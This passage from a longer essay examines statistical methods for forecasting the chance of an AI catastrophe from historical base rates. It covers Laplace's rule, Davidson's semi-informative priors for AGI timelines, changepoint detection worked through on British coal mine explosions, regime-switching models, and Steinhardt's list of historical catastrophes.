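| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.93% | 0.98% | 0.99% |

Under Laplace's rule, real years make up most of the denominator, so the estimate depends heavily on whether there are 4 of them or 70. When X is 300, the denominator already includes 299 imaginary safe years before the record begins, so another 66 real ones change the estimate only slightly.

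But the imaginary years are themselves a kind of start date. Counting from 2022 with X = 300 always gives the same estimate as using Laplace's rule and counting from 1724, 298 years earlier. The start date seems to matter little in the lower rows of the table because the forecaster has already made a bigger choice of the same kind by setting X.

That choice has to come from a reference class. With one imaginary catastrophe, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds that the first catastrophe comes within 299 years. To defend that number, a forecaster would have to point to other things that took about that long to first happen and explain why AI catastrophe belongs with them. The reference class also has to fit the threshold for catastrophe, since X should be much larger for extinction than for a disaster that kills 1% of humanity.

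### Davidson's forecast of general AI

The fullest use of this method is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI isn't a catastrophe, but it had never happened either, so the mathematics is the same.

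The method's four inputs are the start date, the first-trial probability, the definition of a trial (such as a calendar year), and the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls virtual successes. The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1 ÷ (X + n ÷ v). If the chance starts at 1/100, then 100 failures reduce it to 1/200 when v is 1, to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, and only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

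Davidson looked at four reference classes to estimate the first-trial probability. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successful examples had taken a median of 75 years, and Davidson allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out, giving estimates from 1/300 to 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a ceiling of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year, but that rate is now out of date because AI systems have begun to prove famous conjectures.

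The fourth class worked as a check. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the method gives each a high chance of success, it will predict more revolutions per decade than anyone has seen. This led Davidson to a rough ceiling of 1/100. The same check would help with catastrophes, because a prior that gives AI a 67% chance of disaster within a decade should not do the same for every other new technology.

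Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure, and called all four arguments fairly weak. In the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out a risk of counting evidence twice. We know AGI is a very ambitious goal partly because decades of research haven't reached it. If we lower the first-trial probability because the goal is ambitious, and then lower the estimate again for those decades of failure, we use the same evidence both times. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but conceded that hindsight might have made his range too low. Anyone who chooses a first-trial probability for AI catastrophe in 2026 already knows that none has happened, so they can easily count that evidence twice too.

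The report tested several start dates. The year 2000 was roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, and 1650 was roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The earliest, 5000 BC, was for anyone who thinks people have been trying to automate work since society began. These are the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020:

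| First-trial probability | Start 5000 BC | Start 1650 | Start 1956 | Start 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The highest estimates combine a high first-trial probability with a late start. With an early start, a high first-trial probability raises the estimate less, because it predicts an early success and the many trials without one count heavily against it. A late start excludes most of those trials.

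Two of Davidson's models show how strong this effect can be. The first assumed even odds of AGI by the time a single training run used 10^24 operations, Davidson's estimate of the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, and it counted failures from 1956. The second assumed even odds by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, and it counted failures only after training runs passed 10^21 operations. The second model gave each increase in computing power a lower initial chance of success, yet it put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 13%, against 9% for the first. By 2020 the largest training run had come close to 10^24 operations without producing AGI, so the first model's estimated chance of success per increase had already fallen considerably.

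Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. As of December 2026, no system fully meets the report's definition of AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956, counting the six years since 2020 as failures lowers the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370, even though AI progressed faster in those years than ever before.

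Davidson deliberately left out the achievements of AI research and offered the result as a starting point to adjust. In 2021 the missing evidence seemed to justify lower near-term estimates, since the best systems were far from AGI, but it now supports higher ones. A forecast of AI catastrophe made by this method also leaves out relevant evidence, because it counts a year in which an AI system nearly caused a disaster as another safe year.

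### Putting weight on several start dates

A forecaster who can't decide between start dates can give each one some weight. Davidson put 85% on 1956 and 15% on a late start in the central estimate, and 20% and 80% in the high-end estimate. These are initial weights, set without looking at the record. The forecaster then uses Bayes' theorem to update them, multiplying each weight by the probability of the record under that start date's rule and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

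Suppose a forecaster of AI catastrophe starts by giving equal weight to three versions of Laplace's rule, one for each start date. Under the rule, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n trials is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the weights change as follows.

| Start date | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Weight before | Weight after | Forecast for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1.4% | 33% | 5% | 12% |
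| 2012 | 6.7% | 33% | 24% | 40% |
| 2022 | 20% | 33% | 71% | 67% |

The average forecast is 40% with equal weights and 58% with the updated weights. Each safe year lowers the forecast of every rule that counts it, but updating on the whole record shifts weight toward the rule with the latest start date, which also gives the highest forecast. That rule assumes there was no danger before its start date, so the earlier decades without a catastrophe aren't evidence against it.

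If the first-trial probability is 1/300, all three rules assign a high probability to a record with no catastrophes, so the weights hardly change and the average stays at 3.0%. Davidson found a small effect of this kind for AGI. In one comparison, the weight on a rule with a very late start date rose from 50% to 55%, and the combined estimate rose from 13% to 14%.

Laplace's rule also implies that the event will happen eventually, since k ÷ (n + k + 1) approaches 1 as k grows. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant that allows for the possibility that the event never happens, and Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, considers its predictions closer to common sense. Davidson allowed for that possibility by reserving some weight for AGI being impossible to build.

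Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AI being unable to cause a catastrophe at the chosen threshold and 80% on Laplace's rule from 1956. After seventy years without a catastrophe, the weight on impossibility rises to 95%, and the forecast for the next ten years is 0.7%. If the probability of a catastrophe in the first year is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises only to 30%, and the forecast is 3.9%. The lower first-year probability gives the higher forecast because seventy safe years are weaker evidence against it. Davidson pointed out the same reversal for AGI when Sempere defended using Laplace's rule unchanged.

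### Formulas that don't depend on the length of a trial

Laplace's rule has a further defect when the record is a stretch of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

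t ÷ (T + t).

For AI catastrophe over the next ten years, this formula gives a probability of 12.5% with a start date of 1956, 42% with 2012 and 71% with 2022, all slightly higher than Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Sevilla and Erdil start from a prior that doesn't depend on whether the rate is measured per day or per century, but that prior gives no usable answer when no events have been recorded, so they still add a virtual event. They also warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast. A start date of 2022, for example, would give a 96% chance of catastrophe within a century.

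If there have been S events in the past T years, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t ÷ T)^−(S + 1). The exponent becomes −S if the forecaster started the window at the first known event, because such a window is certain to contain an event. This correction applies, for example, to a record of pandemics that starts with the earliest known one.

Sevilla and Erdil apply the method to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. They estimate the chance of at least one in the seven and a half years from mid-2022 at 52% if the record starts with the 2015 earthquake, 62% if it starts in 2010 and 56% if it starts in 1906. The start dates are up to 109 years apart, but the estimates differ by at most 10 percentage points because a longer window also includes more earthquakes. For AI catastrophe, a longer window adds only years without one, which lowers the estimate.

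The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way. Suppose we are observing a catastrophe-free period at a random moment within it. The fraction of the period that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the period will end within t more years only if that fraction is greater than T ÷ (T + t), and the chance of that is t ÷ (T + t). The same reasoning gives a 95% chance that the period will last between T ÷ 39 and 39 × T more years. That range is 1.8 to 2,730 more years without an AI catastrophe if the start date is 1956, and five weeks to 156 years if it is 2022.

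Gott's argument resembles the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of lasting another t years after T years is

(T ÷ (T + t))^a,

where a smaller a means a longer expected future. Gott's formula is the case where a = 1, and it gives even odds of lasting as long again. With a = 0.5, the even-odds point is three times the current age, and the ten-year chance of AI catastrophe from 2022 falls from 71% to 47%. Davidson found that the beta prior behaves in this way once the record is long enough, with the number of virtual successes playing the part of a.

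Davidson nevertheless distrusted such reasoning for short records. A building built a month ago will probably stand for much more than another month, because we know how long buildings last. We don't have similar knowledge of how long AI will go without a catastrophe, but a four-year record is so short that almost any background knowledge would outweigh it.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive has grown greatly over time. If that number keeps doubling, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so during the last doubling before AGI arrives. A randomly chosen person who asks is therefore probably closer to its arrival than Gott's formula implies. The same could be true of people who ask about AI catastrophe, depending on who counts as an observer, which is another choice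 of reference class.

### Counting research or computing power instead of years

Far more AI research happens in a year now than in 1960, so a forecaster could count researcher-years instead of calendar years. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, as in Davidson's central estimate, the next ten years will contain 1.8 times as many researcher-years as the entire history of the field. With researcher-years in place of T and t, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a ten-year chance of AI catastrophe of 65% if the count starts in 1956, 71% if it starts in 2012 and 84% if it starts in 2022.

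The start date matters much less when time is measured by the amount of AI research, because about three quarters of all AI research has happened since 2012. However, the estimates are all very high, and they stay high as long as research keeps growing. Davidson rejected this measure for AGI because even after 1,000 years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever.

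Davidson preferred to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. If research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, just as it does when trials are calendar years. The estimate rises only when a field grows faster than usual. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, so growth of 11% gave AI more trials per year than normal and raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run instead raised it to 15%, though partly because Davidson also gave half the weight to a late start date in that calculation.

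Since the report came out, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster than Davidson's cautious scenario implied. That scenario had computing getting 100 times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest run reaching $100 million, which together imply about 11 doublings. The largest run in 2020 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the largest models have already passed 10^26, more than eight doublings higher.

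Growth in world economic output can be used to count trials over much longer periods. Davidson used it to correct the estimates from a start date of 5000 BC, which had all fallen to about 0.2% because each year of the Bronze Age counted as much as a year of modern research. He made the number of trials proportional to percentage growth in output, so that every doubling of the world economy contains the same number. This reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2.7%, not far below the 4.2% from a start in 1956.

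None of these clocks measures exposure to catastrophe very well. Research and training produce AI systems, but most of the ways a system could kill large numbers of people depend on who uses it and what it has access to. Counting the hours that AI agents have worked with access to real-world systems would measure exposure better. Nearly all of those hours are very recent, so starting the count in 1956 or in 2022 would give almost the same total.

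### Is there really a first trial?

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone assign it a probability that bears on all later ones. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt at AGI that might have worked. Successive years aren't independent attempts either, since each builds on the last.

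Davidson accepted that the model is unrealistic and gave three replies. First, a forecaster can choose a later start date to leave out the years when success was impossible. Second, the forecaster can use a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the chance starts near zero and rises. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, this change raised Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Third, trials are only a convenient way to describe how long something might take. Davidson judged that any other reasonable curve with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

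These replies answer the objection about the first trial fairly well. If 1/300 is shorthand for a 25% chance within a century, it doesn't matter that no single attempt took place in 1956. But the replies assume a figure for the chance within a century, and for AI catastrophe someone still has to estimate it.

Dependence between years is a bigger problem for catastrophes than for AGI, because one disaster can change the chance of the next. The risk in each year also depends on what AI systems can do. Using a later start date accounts for this only crudely, because it means assuming that the risk is zero before that date and constant afterward, while most people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the risk to grow.

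Sempere raised another problem, which applies mainly to the highest threshold. If AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice, so the absence of such a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave 90% to record it, so at that threshold the years without a disaster are nearly as strong evidence as they seem.

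## Statistical methods for detecting a change in a rate

A forecaster can try to estimate a start date from the record instead of choosing one by judgment. A changepoint is a date at which the rate shifts, and a regime is a period in which one stable process governs the rate. The latest changepoint is a natural start date, because everything after it belongs to the current regime. But methods for finding changepoints need events to analyze, so statisticians usually demonstrate them on frequent disasters.

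### One change at an unknown date

A standard example is the record of the 191 British coal mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. In *Gibbs sampler*, Lopes (2014) gives the count for each year and works through the simplest model, in which explosions happen at one constant rate up to some year and at another constant rate after it. The statistician has to estimate both rates and the year of the change.

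If the rate is r a year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k explosions in a year as

exp(−r) × r^k ÷ k!,

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. Multiplying these chances for all 112 years, with one rate before the changepoint and the other after it, gives the likelihood of the whole record.

The model gives every year the same prior probability of being the changepoint. Each rate has a gamma prior, which acts as if the statistician had already seen *a* explosions in *b* years, much like the imaginary years in Davidson's beta prior. After *s* real explosions in *m* real years, the estimated rate is (*a* + *s*) ÷ (*b* + *m*).

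With gamma priors, the statistician can average over all possible rates and get an exact probability for each changepoint. Suppose a and b are both 1, and the record has S explosions in n years, of which s happened in the first m years. The probability that the rate changed after year m is then proportional to

s! × (S − s)! ÷ [(m + 1)^(s + 1) × (n − m + 1)^(S − s + 1)].

The formula makes a change at the end of 1891 about 2.6 billion times as probable as one at the end of 1870. There were 64 explosions in the 20 years up to the end of 1870 and 127 in the 92 years after. Splitting the record at the end of 1891 happens to reverse the counts, with 127 in the first 41 years and 64 in the remaining 71, so the factorials cancel when the two dates are compared. Explosions were still common for two decades after 1870, and a change in that year would put those decades under the lower rate.

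Lopes estimates that the rate fell from 3.12 explosions a year to 0.92. The average estimate of the changepoint is 1890, with a 95% interval from 1886 to 1895. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) reports the same two rates and gives 1891 as the most probable year, with a probability of only 23%.

The evidence that the rate changed is much stronger than the evidence for when it changed. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) reports that the record is about six trillion times as probable under a model with one change as under a model with none. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists testing for a break at an unknown date and estimating that date as separate advances.

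The model doesn't identify the cause of the change. Parliament passed Coal Mines Regulation Acts in 1872 and 1887, and the second falls within the 95% interval. But the size of the industry also affects the number of explosions, and *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) notes that a more precise analysis would adjust for it. A model from *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) could make this adjustment. In that model, the expected count each year is a known quantity multiplied by a factor that changes at an unknown date. The known quantity could be the number of miners at work, as a measure of exposure.

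The number of changes is also uncertain. According to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021), most studies find two, one between about 1885 and 1895 and another around 1945. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) also finds that two changes are most probable, but notes that a model with a smoothly changing rate would favor a gradual decline. If the decline was gradual, no start date separates the old rate from the new one.

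These disagreements would matter to a forecaster at the end of 1962 estimating the chance of at least one explosion in 1963.

| Start of the count | Explosions | Rate per year | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 191 in 112 years | 1.71 | 82% |
| 1892 | 64 in 71 years | 0.90 | 59% |
| 1946 | 9 in 17 years | 0.53 | 41% |
| 1948 | 4 in 15 years | 0.27 | 23% |

Moving the start date from 1946 to 1948 halves the estimated rate, because it removes five explosions from a short window. A changepoint "around 1945" is therefore too imprecise to determine the forecast, even though this series has far more events than any list of global catastrophes.

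### Detecting a change as it happens

Lopes's model looks back over a finished record. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, designed a method that updates after each new observation. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last changepoint. Because nobody knows the run length for certain, the method gives a probability to every possible value. With yearly data, each update has five steps:

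1. For each possible run length, use only the data from that run to calculate the probability of this year's count.
2. Multiply that probability by the current weight on the run length.
3. Split the result in two. One part goes to a run that is a year longer, and the other goes to a run length of zero, meaning that a new regime is starting.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
5. Forecast next year's count by averaging the forecasts from all the run lengths, using these weights.

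The split in step 3 depends on the hazard, the chance of a changepoint in any given year. In the simplest version, the hazard is 1 divided by the average length of a regime in years.

Suppose a forecaster has seen 50 years without a disaster, thinks regimes last 50 years on average, and uses a gamma prior equivalent to one disaster in ten years. For simplicity, put 98% of the weight on the 50-year run and 2% on a regime that has just begun. Now a year with one disaster arrives. The old run gave that a 1.6% chance and the new regime gave it 8.3%, so the weight on the new regime rises from 2% to 9%. A second year with one disaster raises it to 32%, and a third raises it to 65%. (This leaves out the small chance of yet another change during those three years.)

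If the forecaster had instead thought that regimes last 500 years on average, the same three disasters would have raised the weight only to 16%. The forecaster has to choose the hazard, so the method still depends on a judgment about how often the world changes. In the coal example, Adams and MacKay assumed an average gap of 1,000 weeks between changes, or about 19 years.

Online detection can also take a long time to settle on an answer. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) applied a version of the method to the yearly counts of coal mine explosions and found that the most probable run length, meaning the time since the last change, was very unstable. Delaying each estimate until more data had arrived made it steadier. With a delay of 25 or 30 years, it settled on a change in 1891, when the rate fell by about two thirds from three explosions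 a year. A change in the rate of much rarer disasters would usually take longer to confirm.

### When an old regime can return

A changepoint model assumes that the old regime never comes back, but some processes alternate between regimes. In 1989, the economist James Hamilton introduced a model in which the US economy switches at random between recession and expansion. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the statistician infers it from economic growth. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, closely reproduced Hamilton's estimates. In these estimates, output fell by about 0.4% a quarter in recessions and grew by about 1.2% a quarter in expansions. A recession had a 75% chance of continuing into the next quarter, so recessions lasted about four quarters on average. An expansion had a 90% chance of continuing, so expansions lasted about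 ten.

The same method could describe a world that alternates between calm and dangerous periods. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year in a calm period and 5% in a dangerous one. A calm period has a 98% chance of continuing into the next year, and a dangerous one has a 95% chance. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that this year is dangerous, the chance that next year is dangerous is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 20.6%. If a catastrophe happens next year, Bayes' theorem raises that chance to 56%. If none happens, it falls to 19.9%.

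A quiet year is therefore very weak evidence about the current regime. In the long run, the world in this example spends 29% of its time in dangerous periods, and the chance of a catastrophe averages 2.1% a year. Forecasts for the distant future approach that average whatever the current regime is. If past regimes can return, an early start date makes sense, because past dangerous periods show how bad the next one might be.

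Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, treat the changepoint model as a special case of Markov switching in which the process can only move forward to new regimes. They also note that an ordinary switching model, with a fixed set of regimes learned from history, could not capture the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 because the crisis had a different source from any earlier market downturn. They recommend a version that can create new regimes when the data behave in an unprecedented way.

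A model trained on the centuries before AI would have the same limitation. A more flexible model could add an AI regime, but until an AI catastrophe happened, the rate in that regime would depend mostly on the prior.

Switching models can be fragile even with much better data. Hamilton's estimates used about 130 quarters of economic growth data. When Boldin used revised figures for the same period, two other solutions fitted better, and in both the low-growth regime usually lasted only about one quarter. Extending the sample by two years, to 1986, made Hamilton's solution disappear. Ordinary statistical tests also can't easily establish whether a second regime exists, because if there is only one, the switching probabilities have no meaning and the data can't identify them.

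### Why data from before a change can still help

Once a forecaster knows that the rate has changed, it seems obvious to discard the earlier years. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can make a forecast worse. Old data pull the estimate toward the old rate, which creates bias, but they also reduce random error. The average squared error of an estimate is

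bias² + variance,

so including old data is worthwhile when it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. Unlike Reichenbach's rule, this formula specifies how to weigh similarity against reliable statistics, although using it requires knowing how much the rate changed.

Pesaran and Timmermann studied economic regressions, but the same arithmetic applies to disasters. Suppose the rate of disasters was 0.02 a year for 400 years, then 0.03 a year for 20 years. The full record should contain about 8.6 disasters, which gives an average estimate of 8.6 ÷ 420, or 0.0205 a year. This is 0.0095 below the current rate. Random variation adds a standard deviation of √8.6 ÷ 420, or 0.007. Combining the two gives a typical error of √(0.0095² + 0.007²), or about 0.012.

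The last 20 years alone give an unbiased estimate, but they would contain only 0.6 disasters on average. The typical error is √0.6 ÷ 20, or 0.039, which is larger than the rate itself. Most often those years would contain no disasters, and the estimate would be zero.

If the new rate is 0.2 instead, an estimate from the full record misses most of the change and has a typical error of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an estimate from the last 20 years. The two estimates are equally accurate when the new rate is about 0.09, four and a half times the old rate.

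| New rate | All 420 years | Last 20 years | Last 26 years | Average of the 420-year and 20-year estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 0.09 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.10 |

Even after a tenfold increase in the rate, adding six years of data from before the change reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.088. But the forecaster would have to know the size of the change to work out that six is the best number. Averaging the long and short estimates doesn't require this, and it avoids the worst error in every row.

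In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the best methods for handling a small change often didn't try to date it. One of them averaged forecasts from many different start dates. In a simulation with a small change after the 25th of 100 observations, the estimated date was, on average, observation 16. When a change was large, estimating its date and using only later data generally worked well. Pesaran and Timmermann also used the estimated size and date of the change to calculate the best amount of older data to include, but this usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated date.

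They also prove that, in their model, the best share of old data is higher when the change is more recent. If the recent period in the example were four years instead of 20, the new rate would have to exceed about 0.29 a year, almost fifteen times the old one, before the recent data alone gave the better estimate. This supports using a long record to estimate the rate of catastrophes from any cause, even if that rate changed in 2022, but it doesn't support using one for catastrophes caused by AI.

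Squared error is also the same for an estimate 0.1 too low as for one 0.1 too high. A government planning for disasters might consider underestimates much worse and so prefer a later start date. Pesaran and Timmermann note that a forecaster can use their methods with other measures of loss.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of 76 years without an event is exp(−0.02 × 76), or 22%, so a quiet period of that length is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. The chance drops below 5% only after 150 quiet years. The same difficulty affects the debate over whether major wars have become rarer since 1945.

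Increases in the rate are also hard to detect. Suppose the old rate is 0.02 events a year and a forecaster looks for an increase over the next 20 years. If the rate hasn't changed, there is a 6% chance of two or more events and a 0.8% chance of three or more. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the forecaster has to wait for three events. The chance of seeing three or more is only 5% if the rate has doubled, 32% if it has risen fivefold, and 76% if it has risen tenfold.

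The forecaster would need roughly 450 years of data after the change to have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, even if they knew the old rate exactly and knew when the change would have happened. In practice, both are uncertain.

Even sophisticated methods have trouble detecting changes in low rates. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) simulated many series of counts, some with high rates and some with low ones, and multiplied the expected counts in some of them by 1.75. About 100 time steps later, many of the changes in the low-rate series remained undetected, because the same proportional change had produced fewer extra events.

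Brief changes in a rate are harder to detect than lasting ones, because evidence of a lasting change accumulates, though slowly when events are rare. Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes*, prove a limit on detecting jumps in the rate that quickly fade. If there are normally B events per period, random variation is about √B, and in their example no method can reliably detect a jump much smaller than that. With 100 events per period, random variation is about ten, so a brief jump of two or three events could not be reliably detected. The result is for large counts and doesn't give a precise threshold for rare catastrophes.

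### A record with no events

When there have been no events at all, the record can't locate a changepoint. Suppose the rate was r₁ for the first m years and r₂ for the remaining n − m. The chance of no event in one year is exp(−r₁) before the change and exp(−r₂) after it, so the likelihood of the whole record is

exp(−m × r₁ − (n − m) × r₂).

For every possible change date m, the best-fitting rates are r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0, which give a likelihood of 1. All the dates therefore fit equally well, and so does a model with no change. More years without an event would not help, because the result is the same for any n.

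A forecaster might assume that the rate of AI catastrophe rose at some point from one fixed value to a higher one. If no catastrophe has occurred, later dates for the rise have a higher likelihood, because each quiet year is more probable under the lower rate. The best estimate is therefore always the latest date available, just before the present, however long the record is. After another quiet year, the estimate would move forward by a year.

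Bayesian methods still produce a probability for each date, but the differences come from the priors. Setting every count to zero in Lopes's formula, with a prior worth one event in b years before the change and one in d years after it, gives a probability proportional to

1 ÷ [(b + m) × (d + n − m)].

If a forecaster expects the rate to rise during the 70 years from 1957 to 2026, with b = 100 and d = 10, a change at the end of 2025 is 4.3 times as probable as one at the end of 1957. If the forecaster expects a fall and swaps the two numbers, a change at the end of 1957 is 4.3 times as probable as one at the end of 2025. Both results use the same empty record and differ only because of the forecaster's expectation, so neither is evidence about when AI became dangerous.

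A changepoint in AI progress would be easier to find, because there are many measurements of what AI systems can do. But using it as the start date for estimating the rate of catastrophe requires an assumption about how capability affects the risk.

### False alarms from trying many start dates

A forecaster who tries many start dates will find some that make the recent rate look unusual. If the four disasters in the imaginary 1,000-year chronicle happened at random and at a constant rate, a standard test for a recent increase, with a start date chosen in advance, gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If the forecaster instead starts a window at each disaster in turn and reports the most striking result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

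A historian who looks for a dangerous century anywhere in the record is even more likely to find one by chance. If four disasters are scattered at random over 1,000 years, the chance that at least three fall in the last 100 years is only 0.4%, but the chance that at least three fall within some 100-year period is about 10%.

Long series with weak changes can produce many false alarms. *Pi-Change* (2026) tested PELT, a standard changepoint method, on simulated data. In the hardest setting, PELT produced an average of 5.4 false changepoints per series and missed an average of 1.7 real ones. The paper's own method lets the user specify in advance which dates are likely changepoints. Accurate information reduced missed changes, but wrong information made the results worse. A forecaster could specify 2012 and 2022 as likely changepoints for AI, but the output would then partly reflect that assumption.

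*Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (2026) proves that a detector with a high enough threshold can run indefinitely while keeping its total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The proof assumes a large enough set of earlier data for training, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. High thresholds also delay the detection of real changes. *gridcp* (2026), which describes a software package for online detection, gives a similar guarantee but calls the theoretical threshold generally very conservative.

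### Forecasting the next change

Finding the last changepoint doesn't show when the next one will come. Pesaran and Timmermann assume no new changepoint occurs in the period they forecast. They note that without this assumption, the best forecast would have to consider what values might follow a new changepoint.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, built a forecasting method that uses the size and duration of past breaks to estimate how likely a new break is during the forecast period and what might follow it. The method then averages over the possibilities. They applied it to interest rates on US Treasury bills.

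Suppose the current rate of catastrophe is 1% a year, the rate changes once every 50 years on average, and the average rate after a change is 5%. The chance of at least one change within ten years is 1 − exp(−10 ÷ 50), or 18%. The expected rate ten years from now is therefore 0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 5%, or 1.7%. Fifty years from now it is 3.5%. A forecaster who correctly identified the current rate but assumed it would last would use 1% throughout.

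The method estimates the frequency and size of future changes from past breaks. The coal series has only one or two breaks in 112 years, and the record of AI catastrophes has none. For AI, those estimates would have to come from other technologies or from the details of AI itself.

Explosions in coal mines averaged three a year in the six years to the end of 1886, close to the average since 1851, so the counts alone showed little sign of a change. The most useful evidence at that point might have been a draft of the law that Parliament passed in 1887.

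## The historical record of wars, famines and epidemics

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compiled a list of historical catastrophes from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. He kept every event that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when it began. This left 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labor and 3 natural disasters. He also considered technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

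Steinhardt then made a stricter list of 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. The deadliest was the Black Death, which killed about 27% of humanity between 1346 and 1353, and the least deadly was the series of wars that unified China under the Qin in the third century BC, which killed 1.0%.

The table below counts the strict catastrophes from each of four start dates to the end of 2026. The last column gives the chance of 77 years without a catastrophe at the rate between that start date and 1950.

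| Start date | Strict catastrophes | Rate per year | Chance per decade | Chance of 77 calm years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 16 | 0.8% | 7.6% | 53% |
| 1500 | 11 | 2.1% | 19% | 15% |
| 1900 | 4 | 3.1% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1950 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

Steinhardt counted from 1500 and reported a base rate of 2% a year. Starting in 1900 instead of the year 0 quadruples the rate, and starting in 1950 leaves no events. For a record like that, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 11% per decade. The start date also determines whether the calm since 1950 looks remarkable. It is ordinary compared with the previous 1,950 years, but almost impossible to explain as luck compared with the previous 50.

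The rate in the last row is zero only because the Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961 falls just short of the 1% threshold. Steinhardt's figures are 29 million deaths in a world of 2.97 billion people, or 0.98%. Another million deaths would have put the famine on the list and raised the rate since 1950 to 1.3% a year, and historians' estimates of the toll differ by far more than that. The First World War narrowly makes the list with 20 million deaths, or 1.1% of humanity, but an older table in the same draft gives 18 million, which is almost exactly 1%.

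The ten-year limit also matters because it excludes the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed about 2.2% of humanity over 14 years, and the Mongol conquests, which killed about 9% over two centuries.

### Events missing from the record

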